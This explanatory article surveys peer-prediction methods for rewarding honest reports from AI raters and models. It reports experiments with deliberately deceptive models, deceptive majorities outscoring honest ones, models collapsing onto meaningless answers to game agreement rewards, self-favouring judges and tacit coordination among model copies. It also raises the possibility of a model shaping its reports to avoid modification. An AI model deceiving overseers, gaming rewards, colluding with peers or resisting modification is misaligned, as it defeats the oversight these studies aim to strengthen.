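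The researchers had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, and instructed one of them to deceive. The expert model was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question, and used 120,000 such pairs to train the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers used half for training and half for testing, and looked at the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

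The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also built pairs using an AI judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Training on these pairs worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

However, three of the four copies were honest, so the deceptive answers were always in the minority. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not learned to deceive. The experiment therefore suggests that the reward can bring back answers a model already knows, but not that it can teach a model new ones.

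### Small expert models and large participants

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores reveal deception without any training. They instructed some copies of the same model to be honest and others to be deceptive, then measured how well the scores predicted which instructions each copy had received. The participant models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the expert models had between 0.135 and 7 billion.

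AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer-prediction scores became more reliable as the size gap between the participants and the expert model widened, and worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by how much the expert model relies on the source's answer. A strong expert model can predict much of the target's answer without it, so the source makes little difference. Because a weak expert model predicts less well alone, an honest source improves its prediction a lot, and a deceptive source harms its prediction more than it would harm a strong model's.

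The pattern might have arisen because honest answers were similar to one another and in the majority. To test this, the researchers used models from three families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and found the same trend. They found it again with MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

The method takes more computing time than an AI judge. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on all the questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert model takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor. A judge the same size as the expert takes 10 to 30 hours to evaluate one 8-billion-parameter model.

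### When wrong answers score higher

Deceptive answers are not the only wrong ones. In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared the scores with whether each answer was correct, using participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations:

| Parameters of the expert model or judge | Peer-prediction score | AI judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
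| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong, while a score can take any value. But this cannot explain the negative correlation found with the 7-billion-parameter expert model, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

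A designer cannot avoid this simply by choosing a small expert model. One test measured how often the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, the honest version of the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on only 44% of questions, worse than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, the honest version of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher on 81%. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several expert models on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. The designer then needs some checked answers and must assume that the chosen model will also work on tasks nobody can check.

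The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors may differ less in scientific subjects.

Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones when many participants deceive. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert model, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert model, honest copies still scored higher when half of the copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. Under this smaller model, a copy generally lowered its own score if it alone switched to deception, whatever the others were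 doing. Participants can therefore still have an incentive to be honest even when their ranking is unreliable.

These are small models by the standards of late 2026. A 405-billion-parameter model appeared only in a test of whether larger models score higher, which they generally did.

### How good the probabilities are

In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) compared language models' probabilities with people's recorded answers. In one dataset, people saw a word and wrote down the first word that came to mind. Of the people who saw "shove", 94% wrote "push", but "push" made up only 0.05% of all answers. A language model had to estimate both figures from a description of the task and a few examples.

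The best estimates of the log ratio, which Qiu and colleagues use as a score, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for the emotions that readers saw in online comments, and 0.78 for whether one sentence follows from another. On the word task, the main difficulty was estimating how common each answer was overall. When the researchers supplied the true frequencies, one method's correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88.

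Errors in these overall frequencies don't affect honesty, because a source cannot influence ln Pr(target's answer), but they can distort comparisons between sources with different targets. Errors in the other term can reward lying, and asking the model again does not remove them. When Woodrow and Piech asked for the same probabilities ten times, the model's rankings agreed with one another (0.86) much more than with the truth (0.43).

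Woodrow and Piech also tried scoring a teacher's summaries of what 100 programming students understood. A good summary should make a student's code easier to predict. When an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the probabilities of the text directly, as in Qiu and colleagues' method, the teacher's summary beat a generic one in only 27% of comparisons. Woodrow and Piech's method instead asks a model to pick out the student's code from several candidates and lets it answer "other". With this method, the teacher's summary won 88% of the time. The two methods used different models, so the wording of the question may not account for the whole difference.

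### Later training tests

Two later experiments train models with related rewards but without a separate expert model. In one of them, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models solve a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier solutions. The last solution serves as the reference. Each earlier model calculates, as a log ratio, how much its own solution raised the probability of the reference, and this ratio determines how strongly the model trains on that solution. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

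The main tests used models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, although models with up to 8 billion showed similar gains. It is also unclear how the score helps. A solution with a *low* score receives more weight, and the training makes a model more likely to repeat its own solution. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and majority voting do not explain the gains.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Prelec's truth serum to discourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. One model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time it also predicts how its other answers will split between true and false. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

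The peer truth serum, which doesn't require predictions, had a similar effect, but the robust serum did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the improvement comes from rewarding rarer answers more highly. Their reward uses only the model's own responses, so it encourages answers that match the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Neither experiment shows whether a small expert model could keep one of today's strongest models honest.

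### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid asking for probabilities. They ask a language model, the critic, whether two texts seem to come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The critic judges some pairs that do share a source and some that combine texts about different sources. The score is

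(share of same-source pairs that the critic accepts) − (share of mixed pairs that it accepts)

The same-source test extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's agreement beyond chance to written text by using a language model to determine what counts as a match. If the texts were plain verdicts of "good" or "bad" and the critic accepted them whenever they matched, the two methods would be identical.

The score estimates total variation mutual information, which adds up the following over all pairs of reports:

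½ × |Pr(x, y) − Pr(x) × Pr(y)|

By the data processing inequality, a model cannot raise this quantity by distorting what it observed. The best possible critic accepts a pair if the pair is more probable given a shared source than given different sources. This depends only on which probability is larger, so a yes-or-no answer is enough. According to *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), no other measure in the same broad family has this property. However, the original method compares every pair of models, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models.

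### How much a sample can prove

Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation partly because a designer can certify only a limited amount of shared information. Certifying an amount means showing, with high confidence, that the true amount is at least that large, whatever the distribution of answers.

Long texts rarely repeat, so a sample of N pairs may contain no pair twice. Such a sample could have come from an enormous variety of texts, or from a number of equally likely pairs on the order of N². The designer cannot tell which, and has to allow for the smaller variety. Except with probability δ + 1/k, where δ is the error rate the designer accepts and k is any whole number, the certified amount is therefore at most

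ln(2kN²) for Shannon's measure

1 − 1/(2kN²) for total variation

With 100 pairs and k set to 10, the limit for Shannon's measure is 12.2. Raising the limit by one unit takes 1.65 times as many pairs, so certifying 50 units would take about 16 billion pairs. Total variation cannot exceed 1, and its limit with 100 pairs is already 0.999995.

These limits apply to every possible method of certification, but a particular critic may fall far short of them. A total variation close to 1 also means only that the critic can identify which texts belong together, so a short summary that clearly identifies its article can score as well as a thorough one.

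### Detecting unfaithful answers

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten tasks in translation, summarising and peer review. A language model did each task under about 30 different instructions, some asking for faithful work and others for lazy or misleading work. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one unfaithful text. This is the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

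On the nine translation and summarising tasks, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.77 across three methods based on shared information, and 0.70 to 0.77 for the same-source test. When the same model acted as an ordinary judge of quality and could see the source text, it scored about 0.65 to 0.74.

The researchers also changed the surface of the texts in four ways without changing their content. On one summarising task, this lowered the AUC of the same-source test from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The judge's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. They did not test models that deliberately add details to overlap more with other answers, and they note that adding such details could raise scores while making the answers worse.

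The results for peer review were much weaker. The same-source test had an AUC of 0.54. Lu and colleagues' score had an AUC of 0.42, so it ranked the pairs the wrong way round more often than not. The same-source scores of faithful and low-effort AI reviews were almost identical, at 0.90 and 0.89, while real reviews by people scored 0.82. In a test with news articles, summaries that added an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62, and summaries by people scored 0.64.

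The same-source test's advantage over judges may also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini as both critic and judge. On two tasks repeated with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a judge that could see the source text separated good work from bad more clearly than the same-source test did.

### What each method takes on trust

The designer in Bergemann, Koh and Morris's scheme knows the agents' beliefs. With a language model, the designer relies on other assumptions:

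| Method | What the language model supplies | What the designer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The probability of a peer's review | The probabilities are nearly right, and the peer is careful and honest |
| Qiu and colleagues | The probability of another model's answer, with and without the source's answer | The expert model suits the subject and the participants, and enough of the participants are honest |
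| Robertson and Koyejo | A judgement about whether two texts share a source | The critic recognises shared information, and good answers share more of it than bad ones |
| Mytsyk and colleagues | Many answers, each with a prediction of the others | The model's own belief is worth reporting |

An expert model with wrong beliefs can reward lying, just as a misinformed designer can. For example, if the model greatly overestimates the AI system in the running example, raters do best by calling every answer "bad".

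The same-source test doesn't require a separate estimate of how common each answer is, because the mixed pairs provide that information. But a poor critic can still reward lying. The data processing inequality guarantees that lying can't raise the true total variation, but lying can raise the critic's estimate of it. For example, a critic that accepts only identical reports can give a rater a higher score for calling every flaw big than for reporting honestly, as can scoring by agreement beyond chance.

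## Whether AI raters meet the assumptions

An expert model or a critic calculates the scores, but whether those scores reward honesty also depends on the raters. The proofs mostly assume that raters make mistakes independently, hold consistent beliefs, choose the report they expect to earn the largest payment, and care only about that payment. Researchers have tested language models on versions of each assumption, though mostly outside peer-prediction schemes.

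### Mistakes that models share

The running example assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given whether the answer is sound. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how far this holds for language models. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched.

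Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They did so 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if the models chose among the wrong answers at random.

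Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected given two models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group.

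Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two AI answers in 400 pairs with known verdicts:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
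| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The fourth column gives the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise. It is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. The three judges from different companies err together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of strong and weak models have an average correlation of only 0.07, so adding the five small models to all six frontier models raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies were still more accurate by themselves.

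Hard questions explain some of this, since every judge is more likely to get them wrong. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, accounted for only 7% of the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if equally accurate, independent judges had all agreed.

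How often models make the same mistake also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that models almost never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in competition mathematics, but did so on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions. In those cases the models shared a convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks usually use. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

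### What a shared mistake earns

Suppose that a third of the unsound answers in the running example contain an error that AI raters take for correct. Raters call these answers "good" 90% of the time, just like sound ones. They still call the other unsound answers "good" 40% of the time. Overall they say "good" with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Two raters give matching judgements of the same sound answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and of two different answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism rewards agreement beyond chance, so the raters earn 0.82 − 0.68 = 0.14 on each sound answer. They also earn 0.14 on each answer with the shared error, because they respond to the error in the same way. Their average over all answers is 0.08.

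Now suppose that one rater improves and treats the shared error like any other flaw, calling answers that contain it "bad" 60% of the time. It judges 81% of all answers correctly instead of 76%, but its average payment falls from 0.08 to 0.07. If this rater can also tell that the flaw it has found is the shared error, it should expect its peer to say "good" with probability 0.9. That is above the cutoff of 0.8, so the rater can expect a higher payment if it hides the flaw. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that deceptive majorities could outscore honest models.

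Raters who don't notice the error still do best by reporting their own conclusion. When there are two possible answers, scoring raters on agreement beyond chance requires only that their signals be positively correlated, which remains true when their mistakes are correlated. But correlated mistakes make honest reports a worse guide to the truth. A designer who estimated the share of sound answers from the pattern of reports, as surrogate scoring rules do, would get 80% instead of 70%.

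Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. The estimate is rough for very accurate judges because they make few mistakes. With 400 pairs, each of the three judges from different companies erred only about 30 times, and the 95% interval for the correlation between their mistakes ran from 0.42 to 0.68. It is also unknown whether the correlation is the same on questions that nobody can check. The difference between mathematics and science suggests that a designer shouldn't assume a correlation measured in one subject holds in another.

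### Whether a model's beliefs are consistent

In the running example, a rater believes a peer will say "good" with probability 0.9 if an answer is sound and 0.4 if it isn't. If the rater gives the answer a 0.7 chance of being sound, they should expect a peer to say "good" with probability 0.75. Someone can test a language model by asking for its own values of these four probabilities in separate conversations and checking whether the last follows from the other three.

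*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on inferring a hidden fact from records, such as whether a news source was careful, given its past reports. It measured the gap in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a direct answer of 0.80 where the other answers imply 0.75 is a gap of 0.29. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

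Some of these gaps come from the wording of the question. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's tended to persist. A designer could therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency, but less of Gemini's, by averaging answers over several wordings.

AI models follow some simpler rules of probability more reliably than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rarely rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone (0% to 10% of cases in English). But when a condition was made stronger, their probabilities moved in the wrong direction in about 30% of cases.

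How the designer reads a model's belief also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checked whether Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. The sum was off by 0.29 when the researchers took the probabilities from the first piece of text the model would produce, and by 0.12 when they asked the model to state a number. An expert model's score depends on the first kind of probability, whereas the Bayesian truth serum uses stated probabilities.

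Consistent beliefs can still be false. Average errors against the true probabilities in Potash's tests ranged from 0.34 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the running example, a rater who saw "good" believes a peer will agree with probability 0.82, which is only 0.42 log-odds above the cutoff of 0.75 under agreement beyond chance. An error of the size Potash found could therefore make such a rater misjudge which report pays more. (On three of the four kinds of problem, the models made almost no errors when the question supplied every number, but a rater would rarely have those numbers.)

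A designer can run consistency checks without knowing the right answers, and a large gap is a useful warning that a rater's answer may be inaccurate. When Gemini's gap was above 0.5, its direct answer was about four times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1.

### Whether models can predict one another

Schemes that ask for predictions need raters to anticipate how others will answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared how 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine evaluations with the models' predictions. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, and whether the model could predict on which subjects this would happen most.

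| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

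Models seem to have a general theory of how AI systems behave, but little special knowledge of themselves. Frontier models did no better at recognising which tendencies were their own. This partly helps peer prediction, because raters with the same general theory come closer to having a common prior. But a correlation of 0.28 is a weak basis for predicting a crowd's answers. Predictions of plain judgements might be better, since these tests concerned behaviour such as giving in to pressure. A designer can check by asking raters for predictions on a trial batch and comparing the predictions with the reports.

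Mytsyk and colleagues argue that copies of one model given the same prompt automatically share a prior, because everything that shapes their beliefs is identical. But they still have to assume that each copy has beliefs about the others' answers and tries to maximise its own score.

### Learning instead of calculating

An AI rater doesn't have to reason about its payments. Bergemann and colleagues, who model agents with unknown preferences, acknowledge that current AI systems may lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs. The practical question is how a rater behaves after being trained on the payments.

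Feng and colleagues study two raters who choose between two possible answers, "good" and "bad", over a long series of tasks. In each round, a rater gains a point for matching the peer's current report and loses one for matching the peer's previous report. This is one way to reward agreement beyond chance. Each rater chooses among four strategies: reporting honestly, swapping the labels, always saying "good" and always saying "bad". It tracks the total each strategy would have earned so far, and a strategy with a higher total is at least as likely to be chosen next as one with a lower total. As one strategy's lead grows, the probability of choosing it approaches one.

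The proof follows these totals:

1. Always saying "good" gains a point whenever the peer says "good" and loses it again in the next round. The totals for the two constant strategies therefore never leave the range from −1 to 1.
2. Whatever honesty gains, swapping loses. One of these two totals is always at least zero, so the constant strategies can't crowd both of them out.
3. If one rater is mostly honest and the other mostly swaps, both lose on average, and their leads shrink until one of them changes.
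4. Once both lean the same way, each round on average increases their leads, which makes them more likely to continue.

With probability one, both raters end up honest or both end up swapping labels. The rule treats all four strategies alike, so it doesn't favour honesty over swapping. Among many such pairs, some may end up honest and others swapping labels.

After Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the 2022 theorem, a later revision of the paper corrected it by also requiring that the probability of trying anything but the leading strategy shrink fast enough as the lead grows. According to the revision, the paper's simulations don't confirm the result, because they used signals outside the theorem's assumptions and could count a pair that settled on a constant answer as having converged.

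The theorem requires each way of agreeing to be more likely than each way of disagreeing. The running example narrowly fails this condition, because two raters both say "bad" 11.5% of the time, while each kind of disagreement happens 13.5% of the time. An honest rater in the example still earns 0.105 per round against an honest peer, so raters may well converge anyway, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

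### How far trained models resemble these learners

Feng and colleagues' learners get feedback on what each of their four strategies would have earned. A language model in training gets rewards only for the answers it produced, and it can base its report on length, tone or anything else in the text. The learners also start without a preference and choose independently of each other. A language model starts with strong tendencies, and if the raters are copies of one model that train together, each update changes the rater and its peer at once.

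Training a model only to agree with its own other attempts tends to reinforce whichever answer it gave most often at the start. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem on 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer on the other 60%. The wrong answer matches another attempt more often, so training makes it more common, which increases its advantage. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses this process mathematically. Sampling more randomly slows the drift towards the initial majority but does not stop it. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing, but the paper proves that it cannot overturn a wrong majority.

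Training can also lead to answers that ignore the question. Rahman and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, with a reward for matching the majority of its own attempts. It learned to give "0" as its final answer to different problems. In one case its reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams of sugar, but it answered "0" and received the full reward because all its other attempts did the same. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which the reward for agreement suddenly rose as accuracy collapsed.

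Rewarding agreement beyond chance would give a rater nothing for always answering "0". It would still give more for judging by length than for judging honestly, and none of these experiments tests whether training would find such a rule. Before a full training run, a designer can do a short one and track both accuracy on some questions with checked answers and how much the rater's answers vary between questions. But a short run may miss a late collapse. The example from Rahman and colleagues comes from step 846 of training.

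### Raters with something at stake

A rater who cares about the verdict may accept a lower score to influence it. In the running example, under agreement beyond chance, a rater who saw "bad" loses 0.42 points by saying "good", so the rater gains by lying if a "good" verdict is worth more than 0.42 points to them. Larger payments can outweigh this interest, as they can outweigh a bribe, but only if the designer knows how strong the interest is.

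Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Nine models judged, without an answer key, answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

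A judge that shares a model's misconception will sincerely mark the wrong answer as right, even if it has no interest in the result. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A large enough payment could outweigh an interest in the result, but it can't correct a sincere mistake. Blandfort and Pawar found a bias that looks more like self-interest. When asked about harmful behaviour, models gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

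A model might also care about what training does to it. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the possibility that a model that knows it is in training wants to avoid being modified. It would then choose its reports to avoid modification as well as to score well.

Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of judge and judged model against known answers. This check reveals a steady bias, whatever its cause, but it would miss an interest that affects a rater's reports only when the stakes are high, or only when the rater doesn't expect to be checked.

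### Coordination without messages

Gao and colleagues argue against unchecked peer prediction on the assumption that raters can all settle on the same signal that takes no effort to observe. Copies of one model may find this easier than strangers would, because they tend to respond in the same way.

Models can often coordinate without exchanging messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by choosing the same option. People often manage this by choosing whatever stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when asked for a number up to 100. The study used 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

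When told just to pick an option, the models in the main comparison matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. Models from the same family matched more often. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

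A designer can remove that cue by shuffling the options separately for each rater, but shuffling doesn't remove cues from length or tone, which are part of the answer itself. The games also involved only a single choice from a short list, so they don't show whether models would arrive at the same rule for judging hundreds of answers, or whether training on peer-prediction rewards would teach them one.

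One possible test is to give raters material they cannot judge, such as only the opening lines of answers to questions they haven't seen. If they still agree beyond chance, surface features or shared habits must explain much of the agreement. The designer could then subtract this agreement, or choose raters from different families that agree less. Low agreement would show only that the raters weren't coordinating during the test. AISI lists as an open problem what "independent" should mean when a safety method relies on independent AI models.
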